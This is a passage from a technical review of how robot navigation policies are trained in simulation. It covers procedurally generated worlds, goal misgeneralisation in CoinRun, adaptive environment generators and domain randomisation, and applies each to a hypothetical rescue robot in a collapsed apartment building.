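| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The policy trained on scattered obstacles succeeded in almost every run on maps like those it trained on. In mazes it succeeded in 3.3% of runs and collided in 96.7%, because it drove straight toward the goal even when a wall was in the way. The policy trained on mazes ran out of time in 24.6% of runs on average and collided in 8.7%. It had learned a driving speed that suited corridors, so in open areas it overshot the goal and circled it until the episode ended.

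Mixing the generators barely reduced the policy's performance. The policy trained on all four had about a quarter as much maze training as the maze policy, yet it did slightly better in mazes. It collided in only 2.2% of runs on average. Variety within one generator also helped, since the policy trained on the four sets of tiles reached 86.1% without the other generators.

However, the 91.5% average may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of map, because the policy was trained on all four kinds used in the test. The other four policies give a better idea of the likely drop, averaging 91% on their own kind of map and 64% on the other three. A policy trained on four kinds would probably lose less on a fifth, such as a damaged building, but the experiment did not test this.

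### Adding a route planner

Even the mixed policy ran out of time in 19.1% of mazes. It reacts to the last three lidar scans, which is not enough to plan a long detour. Jestel and colleagues therefore added A*, a standard algorithm that finds the shortest path on a map, and gave the policy the directions of the next five half-metre segments of that path.

When retrained with a reward for progress along the path, the mixed policy averaged a 90.2% success rate without the directions and 98.9% with them. In mazes, the rate rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. Memory helped less. A recurrent policy averaged 93.5% without directions, and memory gave no further gain once the policy had them.

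If the planner finds the route, a much simpler program might be able to follow it. The team tried a classical controller that steers toward a point half a metre ahead on the path and never slows down for corners. With its speed capped at 1 m/s, it succeeded in 96.8% of runs, better than the learned policy without directions, but its success rate fell to 61.7% at 1.5 m/s and 24.9% at 2 m/s. The learned policies could drive at up to 3 m/s because they braked before tight passages. Robots move slowly through rubble anyway, so learned speed control would matter less there than in a warehouse. On level floors with a good map, a slow classical controller may be the more sensible choice because engineers can check it more easily.

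In the simulation, A* planned on a complete map, but the rescue team does not have a good one. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that suggests intermediate goals from the current lidar scan alone. It scores random points around the robot, favouring points the robot can reach safely that lie near the edge of whatever blocks the way to the goal. It also avoids the robot's last eight positions. On 100 cramped simulated courses, the program raised the success rate of an existing learned planner from 71.3% to 86.0%. Time-outs fell from 21.0% to 4.5%, while collisions rose from 7.7% to 9.5%. The rescue team would welcome fewer time-outs but would have to look closely at the extra collisions.

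In four real courses, the learned planner got stuck every time without the suggested goals but reached the target with them. The program also worked on a four-legged Unitree Go2, but that robot found its target using a radio tag the researchers had placed there. Nobody could place a tag in the unexplored part of a collapsed building.

Jestel and colleagues ran few physical tests. They drove a small wheeled robot around a lab they had mapped beforehand so that the robot could work out its position. The mixed policy reached its goal among tables, traffic cones and footballs, none of which had appeared in training. In a maze-like course, the policy trained on scattered obstacles hit the dividing wall, much as it had in simulation, and the mixed policy drove into the same dead end twice. The researchers report no physical runs with the planner's directions.

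A handful of runs like these can show that a policy can work on hardware and that a failure seen in simulation also happens in reality, but they are too few to establish a success rate. Even a policy that succeeds in only 5% of runs could pass a single trial. The lab also had a flat floor and a finished map, so the runs don't show how the policy would perform on rubble.

### What a large number of levels can and cannot do

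Much of the early evidence for generating large numbers of worlds comes from video games. In CoinRun, a simple game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the right-hand end without touching an obstacle. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, agents did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. The agents that did best got a new level in every episode, about two million in all.

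Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended this work to a set of 16 games called Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. These agents became good at the first few levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

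Training on many levels therefore stops an agent from memorising individual layouts. In both studies, however, the same generator made the training and test levels. The results show how many samples an agent needs to learn what one generator produces, but not how it would perform in a world from another source.

ProcTHOR (2022) applied the same idea to household robots. It generates furnished houses from a short specification, such as two bedrooms, a kitchen and a living room. Policies trained on 10,000 of these houses set records on several simulated benchmarks. In *Phone2Proc*, Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues later put such a policy on a small robot with a single colour camera. The robot had to find objects such as an apple, a bed or a television in five real places, and it succeeded in 34.7% of trials.

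### Scanning the target building

Deitke and colleagues doubled that figure by generating houses that resembled the building the robot would enter. Someone walks through the building with a phone for up to ten minutes while an app records the walls, doors, windows and large furniture. The generator keeps this layout but picks different furniture of the same type and similar size, then adds random small objects, floor clutter, surface materials and lighting. In about an hour on eight graphics cards, it produced 1,000 variants of a building, on which the policy then trained. The table shows success rates over 15 real trials per policy in each place.

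| Place | General houses | Variants of the scanned place |
|---|---|---|
| Test apartment | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Six-room apartment | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Three-room apartment | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| Conference room | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Cafeteria | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Average | 34.7% | 70.7% |

Variation in the training scenes mattered as well as their resemblance to the real apartment. The researchers had an exact digital replica of the test apartment, which had taken five days to make. A policy trained only in the replica succeeded in every simulated run and in 73.3% of real ones, the same real success rate as the policy trained on variants. But the replica policy failed when the researchers moved objects by 1.5 m, rearranged the furniture or let people walk around, while the policy trained on variants handled all of these changes. Most of these comparisons used single runs. The researchers used 15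 runs to test a change in the camera's field of view, and the replica policy succeeded in 26.7% of them, compared with 66.7% for the policy trained on variants.

A rescue team could rarely do the same. Nobody can walk through the collapsed part of the apartment block with a phone. An old scan or floor plan shows the building before the collapse, and the replica policy failed after changes far smaller than a fallen ceiling. The team could still generate variants from an old plan by adding random damage to it. The robot could also scan the first 25 m of its route and send the result back while the radio works. The team would have to guess the layout of the remaining 35 m, where no one can intervene.

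The team would also need to generate the variants and retrain the policy while people wait for help. It seems more practical to generate damaged versions of common local building types long before a disaster. After a disaster, the team could use whatever scan it gets to check whether the building resembles any of them.

### Patterns that a generator leaves in place

In every level of the original CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end, so an agent never sees it anywhere else, however many levels it plays. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

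The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other, and the network learned the one that was apparently easier. When they made the end wall passable, the agent kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got that far.

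A success rate can make this failure look like partial understanding. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and found that the agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that lay in its way rather than seeking them out.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could handle coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level. In a maze game with cheese in or near the top right corner, though, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

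A building generator can easily contain a similar pattern. Suppose a programmer places weak slabs only in the middle of rooms, so that the doorways stay passable. The robot can then learn to hurry through doorways and test the ground only once it is well inside a room. In the invented building, one of the six doubtful slabs may lie directly behind one of the three doorways, and the robot would trot onto it at full speed. Testing in more worlds from the same generator would not reveal the problem, because the floor behind every doorway in them is sound.

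The team can search for such patterns before training. Ten yes-or-no features, such as "doorway ahead", "weak floor" and "dust in the air", form 45 pairs with four combinations each. A short script can count how often each of these 180 combinations occurs in the generated worlds. If a combination never occurs, either it is impossible in reality or the training worlds are missing a real case.

The remedy here is to choose each slab's strength independently of where the doorways are. The robot may need a larger share of such worlds than the 2% from CoinRun suggests, because the coin is plainly visible on the screen, while a weak slab may look exactly like a sound one. If the two look the same, the frequency of weak slabs in the generator directly affects the robot's behaviour.

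### Generators that adapt to the robot

Fixed frequencies also waste practice, because the robot soon masters most random worlds. A generator could instead look for the worlds where the robot does worst, but it would then produce impossible ones, such as a goal behind solid walls. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this with a method called PAIRED. It trains three networks together: a generator, the policy that the team wants to use, and a rival policy. One round works as follows:

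1. The generator sets the free parameters of a world, such as the positions of its walls.
2. Both policies attempt this world several times.
3. The program estimates the *regret*, which is how much better the policy could have done:

   regret ≈ best score of the rival − average score of the policy

4. The generator and the rival earn more reward when the regret is high, and the policy earns more when it is low. All three networks adjust, and the next round begins.

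Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The regret is 0 in an impossible world, where both policies score 0, and in an easy world, where both score 1. If the rival always gets through a narrow gap and the policy succeeds only 20% of the time, the regret is 0.8, and the generator learns to make more such gaps. Once the policy has mastered them, the regret disappears and the generator has to produce something harder. In Dennis and colleagues' tests, policies trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than policies trained on random or worst-case worlds.

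The regret estimate can miss hazards that matter in a damaged building. If the policy and its rival both fall through the same slab, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is in an impossible world. A better policy would have stopped at the edge, but the generator isn't rewarded for producing that slab again until one of the two learns to stop there.

Later methods changed how the program chooses its worlds. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) builds on a version of Prioritized Level Replay that has no generator network. This version creates worlds at random, estimates the regret in each from errors in the policy's reward predictions, and keeps the most useful worlds for training.

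Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that regret-based training can stop making progress too early. Some regret is unavoidable. For example, a robot facing two identical corridors will sometimes choose the wrong one, however well it has learned. When such worlds have the highest regret, the generator keeps producing them, although the policy could still improve elsewhere. Policies trained with their method, ReMiDi, kept learning in tests where ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

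Jiang and colleagues identified a further problem with adaptive generators, which change how often hazards occur. Their example is a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy. Ice is difficult, so the generator produces a lot of it, and the car learns to drive slowly even in good weather. This happens only when the car cannot see whether there is ice ahead. If its sensors can detect this, the frequency of ice in training no longer affects the best action, provided that training includes both icy and ice-free roads.

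The same effect can be calculated for the rescue robot with some invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of the slabs in real damaged buildings are weak, and that cracks are visible on 60% of weak slabs and 20% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a cracked slab is weak is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.25

If the generator makes half of all slabs weak, the same calculation gives 0.75. A robot trained there would act as if cracked slabs were three times as likely to be weak as they are, and it might run out of time looking for a way around slabs that would have held. The opposite error is more dangerous. If weak slabs fall to 2% of the training worlds because both policies fail on them, the figure drops to about 0.06, and the robot is more likely to walk onto a cracked slab.

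Jiang and colleagues' remedy, SAMPLR, still selects difficult worlds for practice but corrects what the policy learns from them. At each step, it estimates how likely different hidden conditions would be in reality, given the robot's observations so far. It then samples one set of conditions from that estimate, simulates the robot's action under them, and trains the policy on the result. In their two test domains, this produced robust policies where ordinary replay failed.

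The method requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, and most can. It also requires knowing how often hazards occur in real buildings, but nobody has reliable figures for the share of weak slabs in collapsed apartment blocks. A team might also decide to train a somewhat overcautious robot, depending on how the team weighs a fall against a delay.

### Building worlds around a robot's failures

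Regret shows that a policy does badly in a world, but not why. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) presents WEDGE, a method that looks for the reason first. It is designed for robots that search houses for objects.

WEDGE first runs the finished policy on a set of test episodes and records measurements such as the number of rooms, the route length and how visible the target is. A language model then receives 15 successes and 15 failures and proposes a feature that might separate them, written as a short computer program. One example is the share of the route the robot must cover before it can see its target. WEDGE keeps a feature only if it passes several checks on the full set of episodes. One check is that the success rate must differ clearly between the third of episodes with the lowest feature values and the third with the highest.

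WEDGE then generates worlds with the feature that has the largest such difference by moving the target, the starting point or the walls. It runs the policy five times in each world and keeps those where the policy succeeds two or three times. Training continues on these worlds, which are hard enough to teach the policy something while still producing some successes.

The researchers compared one round of this with the same amount of extra training on either random worlds or worlds chosen only because the agent had failed in them. The figures are success rates in ProcTHOR houses.

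| Agent | Before | Random worlds | Difficult worlds | WEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained in ProcTHOR | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% |
| Uni-NaVid, trained in another simulator | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, given examples instead of training | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% |

Extra practice on random worlds made Uni-NaVid worse. The gains from WEDGE are modest, and Gemini's gain of 2.7 points, measured on 300 episodes, is about one standard error. Still, all three agents improved with WEDGE, and the two also tested in a second simulator improved there as well. The ProcTHOR policy did better with the 668 worlds that passed the five-run test than with all 4,215 that had the right feature.

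All the tests were in simulators, so it remains unknown whether a physical robot would benefit. WEDGE looks for the causes of failure in general, so a rescue team would need to add a separate search for the causes of harmful failures. The team would also need to change the five-run test, because it discards worlds where the policy always fails, and these may include the most dangerous ones. No diagnosis can find a weakness that the simulator can't represent, so weak floors will never be identified as a cause of failure if the simulated floors can't break.

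### A generator for the damaged apartment block

*HEROES* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and Bera, 2023) describes a simulator in which users assemble a building from ready-made rooms of brick, concrete or wood and then make it collapse. Each room is made of many pieces held together by joints, and a piece breaks loose when the strain on one of its joints exceeds a set threshold. A simulated earthquake strains every joint equally. An explosion strains nearby joints most and throws the pieces outward, while a partial collapse builds up strain in one area. The rubble can move when a robot steps on it.

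HEROES is limited too, because each type of room always breaks into the same pieces and only the way they scatter changes. Its detailed physics also needs a lot of computing power, so a team would probably train mostly in simpler worlds and use collapsing ones for the rest.

Chaudhary and colleagues trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 in the simulator and tested it on an outdoor rubble field. They report that it crossed difficult ground with some loss of performance, but give no figures. The robot kept learning from real data during the test, so this was not a zero-shot transfer.

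The specification below describes the invented building, and its values are also invented. The ranges extend well beyond the site's known figures so that the site does not lie at the edge of what the robot has practised.

| Feature | What the generator produces |
|---|---|
| Route | 30 to 100 m long, with one to six doorways and up to three flights of stairs |
| Layout | Apartment plans, mazes and tile maps in equal shares |
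| Doubtful slabs | Up to ten per route, each with a 20% chance of being weak, regardless of its position |
| Weak slabs | Sag, crack or break under the robot's 50 kg, sometimes only after a delay |
| Collapsed structure | Tilted floors, low ceilings, holes partly hidden by debris |
| Debris | Loose pieces that shift underfoot, with a new fracture pattern in every world |
| Stairs | Missing or broken steps, rubble on the treads |
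| Doorways | Some jammed or half buried, some blocked only after the robot has passed through |
| People | Lying still or moving, some partly covered by debris |
| Radio | Fails at a distance between 10 and 40 m |
| Unreachable goals | One world in ten |

An ordinary house generator produces almost none of these features, from weak slabs to people. The unreachable goals are meant to teach the robot when to stop, which requires a higher reward for stopping in a clear spot than for falling or stopping in a doorway. Randomising the sensors and physics adds variation in dust, friction and delays.

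The 20% chance that a doubtful slab is weak determines how much practice the robot gets with weak slabs. On a route with six doubtful slabs, 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, of the worlds contain at least one weak slab. Without the other 26%, the robot could learn to expect a weak slab on every route. If a doubtful slab lies behind each of three doorways, about 49% of the worlds have at least one doorway that leads onto weak floor, so the robot can't learn to treat all doorways as safe. Since the real share of weak slabs is unknown, the team should train several policies with different values for this chance and compare how they behave on a slab with visible cracks.

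The team should also log the settings of every world, including any changes an adaptive generator makes to the frequencies. The list leaves out the passage networks so that the team can test the policy on a generator it has not trained on. In Jestel and colleagues' experiment, only maps from an unfamiliar generator revealed that a policy with a 99.5% success rate would drive into walls.

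## Randomising sensors, delays and physics

The generator creates the buildings, but the simulator also needs values for the grip of each floor, the delay of each motor and the error in each distance reading. When the rescue team knows only a plausible range for a value, domain randomisation trains the policy across that whole range.

### The algorithm

Engineers first choose which properties of the simulator to vary. Write ξ for the list of their values, for example a friction coefficient of 0.5, a motor delay of 8 ms and a body mass of 52 kg. The engineers also choose a probability distribution p(ξ). In the simplest case, this is a minimum and a maximum for each property, with every value in between equally likely. Training then repeats four steps:

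1. Draw a list of values ξ from p(ξ).
2. Start an episode in a simulator set to those values.
3. Run the policy, which doesn't receive ξ, and record its rewards.
4. Adjust the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely, and return to step 1.

The goal is the highest average return over all the simulators that p(ξ) can produce:

J(π) = E_ξ∼p(ξ) [ J(π, ξ) ]

where J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π when the simulator has the values ξ.

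Training maximises the average score, so the choice of distribution affects how much risk the policy takes. Suppose a fast trot scores 100 on a rough floor and 20 on a slippery one, where the robot often falls, while a slow walk scores 70 on both. If half of the episodes have slippery floors, the trot averages 60 and the walk 70, so training favours the walk. If only one episode in ten has a slippery floor, the trot averages 92, so training favours the trot, although the robot still falls on slippery floors. A policy with memory could do better than either, because the robot can start slowly, detect whether its feet slip, and trot only if they hold. Researchers often combine randomisation with memory for this reason, and theory supports doing so.

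Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) report in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that most projects draw the randomised values once per episode, although there is no rigorous theoretical reason to do so. Changing them at every time step makes learning noisier and can produce absurd physics. In the review's example, a simulator repeatedly changes the sizes of stacked cubes but not their positions, so the cubes lose contact or overlap. Random pushes on the robot can change at every step without this problem.

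The rescue robot needs to train with friction that varies across the floor, because it may step from dry concrete onto wet dust within one episode. Its simulator can draw a friction value for each patch of floor at the start of the episode and keep those values fixed until the end.

The values also have to make physical sense. A very small mass can make the simulation unstable, and a negative mass is meaningless. Engineers can rule out negative masses by varying the logarithm of the mass instead of the mass. Muratore and colleagues also suggest varying at least one visible property, such as object size, so that anyone watching the simulation can check that the values change.

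### How the method developed

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors of robots whose control programs they evolved by selection. Muratore and colleagues call this arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. In 1997, Jakobi made a stronger claim than later experiments support, proposing that a controller that evolves to work reliably in a suitably noisy simulation will also work in reality, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is.

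In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) applied the idea to camera images, training a drone to fly along corridors using one colour camera and no real images. The simulated corridors had random wall textures, lighting and furniture, and looked far from realistic. In one university building, the real drone flew 164 m with six collisions, or about one every 27 m. In another, with narrower corridors and glossy walls, it flew 55 m with four, or about one every 14 m. At the lower collision rate, the rescue robot would hit something about twice on its 60 m route.

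A simpler policy, which only predicted whether the next metre was free, collided about twice as often over the same distances. Both policies had trained on randomised images, so the flights don't show how much the randomisation helped. Sadeghi and Levine tested that separately by comparing how well differently trained networks marked free space in 620 real images. The network trained on random textures did better than networks trained on fixed textures and one trained on a realistic scan of one of the two buildings. However, Muratore and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alghonaim and Johns in which better rendering was associated with better transfer. The scan showed a single building with a single appearance, so its disadvantage may have been a lack of variety, and realism and variety may both help.

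*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) tested whether random textures could also teach a network to locate objects, which requires more precision than avoiding walls. The simulator covered tables, floors and objects in plain colours, gradients and checker patterns, added up to ten distracting objects, and moved the lights and camera. The trained network located eight kinds of geometric object in 480 real webcam images with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Removing random noise from the training images did not affect accuracy, but the number of textures, the distracting objects and the random camera positions did.

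In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the physics instead of the images. They trained a robot arm to push an object to a target. The policy had memory, so the arm could respond to how the object moved. A second network, used only during training, estimated future rewards. It received the true physical values, which made learning easier.

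OpenAI used randomised simulations in 2018 to train a robot hand to handle objects with its fingers, a task that depends heavily on friction and contact. In 2019, for a hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice of randomisation ranges, which they had previously set manually. Training began with almost no variation. The program regularly tested the policy at the edge of each range and widened the range if performance there was good enough. Gradual widening worked better than training on the final ranges from the start.

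### Finding the disturbances that matter

A simulator has hundreds of properties, and each one that varies makes the task harder to learn. *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026) measured which disturbances hurt a navigation policy before training on them. The policy steers a drone or a walking robot by sending it a velocity. It receives the distance to fixed obstacles in 144 directions and the positions, speeds and sizes of up to five moving ones, plus two seconds of history for the moving obstacles and the robot's own motion.

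The team first trained this policy in a clean simulation, then switched on one disturbance at a time in scenes with moving obstacles.

| Disturbance | Range used in later training | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Missed moving obstacles | Each detection disappears with 30% probability | More than 5 points |
| Noise in distances, positions and speeds | Random errors of a fixed typical size | About 1 to 3 points |
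| Sensor delay | 0 to 100 ms | About 1 to 3 points |
| Command delay | 0 to 40 ms | About 1 to 3 points |
| Response to speed commands | 60% to 140% of the normal controller gain | About 1 to 3 points |
| All together | As above | More than 10 points, or more than 15 in the densest scenes |

The separate losses add up to roughly 9 to 17 points, so the combined loss is about what one would expect if the disturbances acted independently. Together, the disturbances also made the robot change speed about 2.5 times as much as in the clean simulation, which on a real robot means jerky motion.

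Any team can easily copy this procedure, because it requires only test runs and no retraining. The ranking may not apply to the rescue robot, though, because the robot will meet few moving obstacles and the test did not cover friction. Xu and colleagues also counted only successes, while a rescue team would record harmful failures separately for each disturbance.

### Training on the disturbances

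Xu and colleagues then continued training both their policy with memory and one that used only the current observation, with all the disturbances switched on. The table shows success rates with the disturbances present, from 10,000 test runs for each policy at each of three obstacle densities.

| Policy | Trained on disturbances | Fixed obstacles only | Moving obstacles too | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
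| Without memory | No | 99.3% | 86.4% | 92.85% |
| Without memory | Yes | 68.8% | 85.8% | 77.30% |
| With memory | No | 99.7% | 81.3% | 90.54% |
| With memory | Yes | 99.9% | 88.3% | 94.08% |

In scenes with moving obstacles, the extra training recovered about 7 of the more than 10 points that the policy with memory had lost to the disturbances. The same training made the policy without memory much worse, and almost all of the decline was in scenes with only fixed obstacles. This is odd, because the other scenes contain the same fixed obstacles plus moving ones, so they should be harder.

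Xu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the missed detections may be the cause. Every training scene contained moving obstacles, and the simulator hid some of them at random. A policy without memory can't distinguish an area with no moving obstacles from one where the sensors missed them, so it may have learned to hesitate whenever it detected none. A policy with memory can use later detections, because a real obstacle usually reappears a moment after it is missed. Counting collisions and time-outs separately would help test this explanation.

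The two policies also differ in their network design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory. It also doesn't show how much the results would vary if the team trained each network again. The best policy beats the simplest one by only 1.2 points overall, although its speed changes are about half as large. The experiment shows most clearly that randomisation can make a policy much worse, so a team should always compare the new policy with the previous one.

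The test disturbances came from the same ranges as the training disturbances. As a harder check, the team moved the policy to Gazebo, a simulator with different physics, sensor models and robot properties. In 100 trials at each density, it succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenes with fixed obstacles and in 94%, 85% and 81% of increasingly dense scenes with moving obstacles. An older version of the policy succeeded in 68%, 65% and 50% of the scenes with moving obstacles, but its training and network also differed, so the gain doesn't come from randomisation alone. A conventional planner, EGO-Planner, did as well as the new policy among fixed obstacles and moved more smoothly.

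The same policy also ran on a real drone and a four-legged Unitree Go2 without further training. These runs included people walking toward the robots, but the team gives no success rates for them. A separate safety filter could correct the policy's commands on the real robots.

The robot still had trouble with narrow gaps. With less than 10 to 20 cm of free space on each side, it could hover or step back and forth without going through. Xu and colleagues blame the widely spaced distance readings, which are 10 degrees apart horizontally, or about 35 cm at a distance of 2 m. If debris narrowed one of the three doorways in the rescue example to 70 cm, a robot 45 cm wide would have 12.5 cm on each side. The policy might not detect the edges precisely enough to go through. More random noise in training wouldn't help, because the policy needs more readings.

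### When randomisation is unnecessary or not enough

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, questioned whether walking robots need random physics. An earlier team had found that policies for Unitree's four-legged Laikago failed on the real robot without further adaptation. Xie and colleagues trained Laikago policies without randomisation, and the real robot successfully trotted and paced (moved both legs on one side together). The trotting robot stayed upright with 10 kg of extra load or 16 ms of added delay, close to the simulated limits of 9 kg and 17 ms. The simulator was less reliable for slopes, where the trotting robot could climb 11 degrees in simulation but only 4 in reality.

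To find out why the earlier policies had failed, the researchers copied two design choices from those policies. The first was to leave the body's velocity out of the observation. The table shows the largest disturbance each pacing policy tolerated in simulation, averaged over three training runs, and the result on the real robot.

| Pacing policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
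|---|---|---|---|---|
| With velocity, not randomised | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Succeeded |
| Without velocity, not randomised | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| Without velocity, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |

The randomised policy, trained with varying mass, inertia, motor gain and delay, tolerated far more delay than the others but less extra mass. On the real robot, the policies without velocity input could not control sideways motion, and the robot often fell sideways. Adding random sideways pushes to the training didn't fix this.

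The second design choice was a stiff motor controller. Xie and colleagues normally set k_p, the gain that converts joint-angle error into torque, to 40, so an error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) produces 4 newton-metres. With k_p at 160, the same error produces 16. If a foot reaches the ground slightly later than in simulation, the stiff controller still forces the leg toward its planned position, while the softer one lets the leg give way. With the stiff controller, the real robot sometimes kicked its feet backward in the air, and policies failed whether or not they were trained with randomisation.

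Where the policy already worked, randomisation reduced the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the real robot. Xie and colleagues conclude that engineers should randomise only properties that tests have shown to matter.

Randomisation can still be useful, and part of the evidence comes from the same paper. When the researchers varied only the delay, by up to 20 ms, the robot tolerated a delay of 32 ms instead of 17, both in simulation and in reality. The Laikago didn't need the extra tolerance because its own delay was under 4 ms, but a robot with slower electronics would. The tests also left out floor friction, which the researchers had not found to be a problem, but friction clearly affected Naik and colleagues' robot on wet vinyl.

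The failures with missing velocity and stiff motors are weaker evidence against randomisation, because one can support randomisation without claiming that it can replace a missing measurement or fix a poor controller. These policies also had no memory. A policy that could compare successive joint readings might have estimated the velocity, though Xie and colleagues did not test this. If a policy still fails after sensible randomisation, an engineer has reason to check the observations and the motor controller before widening the randomisation ranges further.

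The lower speed would hardly matter to the rescue team, since crossing 60 m of level floor at 0.9 m/s instead of 1.1 m/s takes only about 12 seconds longer. Losing tolerance to extra mass and pushes is more worrying, because the robot may carry wet debris on its back or be hit by falling plaster. A team should therefore test a randomised policy against disturbances it did not meet in training as well as those it did.

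### Choosing the ranges

A range that is too narrow leaves out the real value. Naik and colleagues' friction range, which went down only to 0.6, would give the rescue robot no practice on wet plaster dust with a coefficient of 0.3. But making every range very wide can prevent the policy from learning anything.

In an extreme example from *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target. The simulator varied 17 properties, including the box's mass and the friction in the arm's joints. Ten policies were trained on the full ranges from the start, and none learned anything useful. The arm failed in all 30 real attempts with these policies, but succeeded in 13% of attempts with policies trained without randomisation.

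Their alternative, DORAEMON, widens the ranges only while the policy keeps succeeding. It measures the spread of p(ξ) by its *entropy*, which is larger when the distribution covers more values more evenly. For a single property with a uniform range, entropy is the logarithm of the range's width. The method solves

maximise entropy of p(ξ), subject to success rate ≥ α

where α is a success rate that the designer chooses. Each round works as follows:

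1. The program runs K episodes with values from the current distribution and marks each as a success or a failure.
2. The learning algorithm updates the policy from these episodes.
3. The program estimates the success rate under a slightly different distribution from the same episodes, without running new ones:

   estimated success = (1/K) × Σ [ p_new(ξ_k) / p_old(ξ_k) ] × σ_k

Here σ_k is 1 if episode k was a success and 0 otherwise. An episode counts double if the new distribution would produce its values twice as often as the old one.
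4. The program picks the distribution with the highest entropy that keeps the estimate at or above α. A limit on the size of each change keeps it close to the old distribution.

If success has already fallen below α, the program first moves to a nearby distribution where the policy does better, which may mean narrowing the ranges again.

In a simple test that included impossible conditions, a cart had to hold its position on a slope of unknown steepness. If its motor can push with a force equal to half the cart's weight, the cart can hold on slopes up to 30 degrees, because sin 30° is 0.5. DORAEMON widened the range of slopes until failures on the impossible ones brought the success rate down to α. The cart still learned to hold its position on every slope where that was physically possible.

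In the box-pushing task, the researchers compared DORAEMON with other ways of setting the ranges, testing each method in 10,000 simulated attempts and 30 real ones.

| Training ranges | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 15.06% | 13.33% |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| OpenAI's automatic widening | 30.45% | 26.67% |
| LSDR | 37.77% | 46.67% |
| DORAEMON | 66.57% | 60% |

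LSDR searches for the training distribution that gives the best average performance over a range the designer has set. DORAEMON beat LSDR by only four successes out of 30 in the real trials, which could be chance, but the simulated results are much clearer. Tiboni and colleagues suspect OpenAI's method did worse because it uses data inefficiently. About half of the original training took place at the edges of the ranges, and each of those tests could change at most one range.

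The policies trained with DORAEMON receive a short history of past states and actions, which partly answers the criticism that randomisation makes robots too cautious. In one real run, the arm touched the box lightly, the box began to turn, and the arm moved its gripper to allow for the uneven weight. A policy without memory would need to use the same compromise movement for every box.

Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5 in all their experiments, so training could keep widening the ranges while half of the episodes failed. That failure rate is acceptable for pushing a box. The rescue team could add a second limit, such as no more than 1% of episodes ending in a harmful failure, and stop widening the ranges when training reaches either limit.

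*Active domain randomisation*, which Mehta and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the outer ranges fixed and changes how often each value occurs. As Tiboni and colleagues explain, a second learning program chooses the simulator's values and earns a reward when the policy behaves very differently from normal. If the robot walks the same way at every body mass but changes its gait on slippery floors, it gets more practice on slippery floors. This avoids wasting episodes on properties that don't affect the robot's behaviour.

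However, someone still has to choose the outer ranges. The method can also distort how often hazards occur, the problem Jiang and colleagues identified in adaptive world generators.

### Fitting the ranges to real data

Critics can also object that engineers largely guess the ranges. *Offline domain randomisation* answers this by fitting the distribution to recordings of the real robot before training begins. For each recorded step, the robot was in state s, took action a and ended up in state s′. The method chooses the distribution, described by its average values and spread φ, that makes these recordings most likely:

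maximise over φ: Σ log E_ξ∼p_φ [ P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ]

where P_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a simulator with the values ξ would produce the same next state. If the real robot moves later than most simulated ones, for example, the fitted distribution shifts toward longer delays. The policy then trains on values drawn from this distribution.

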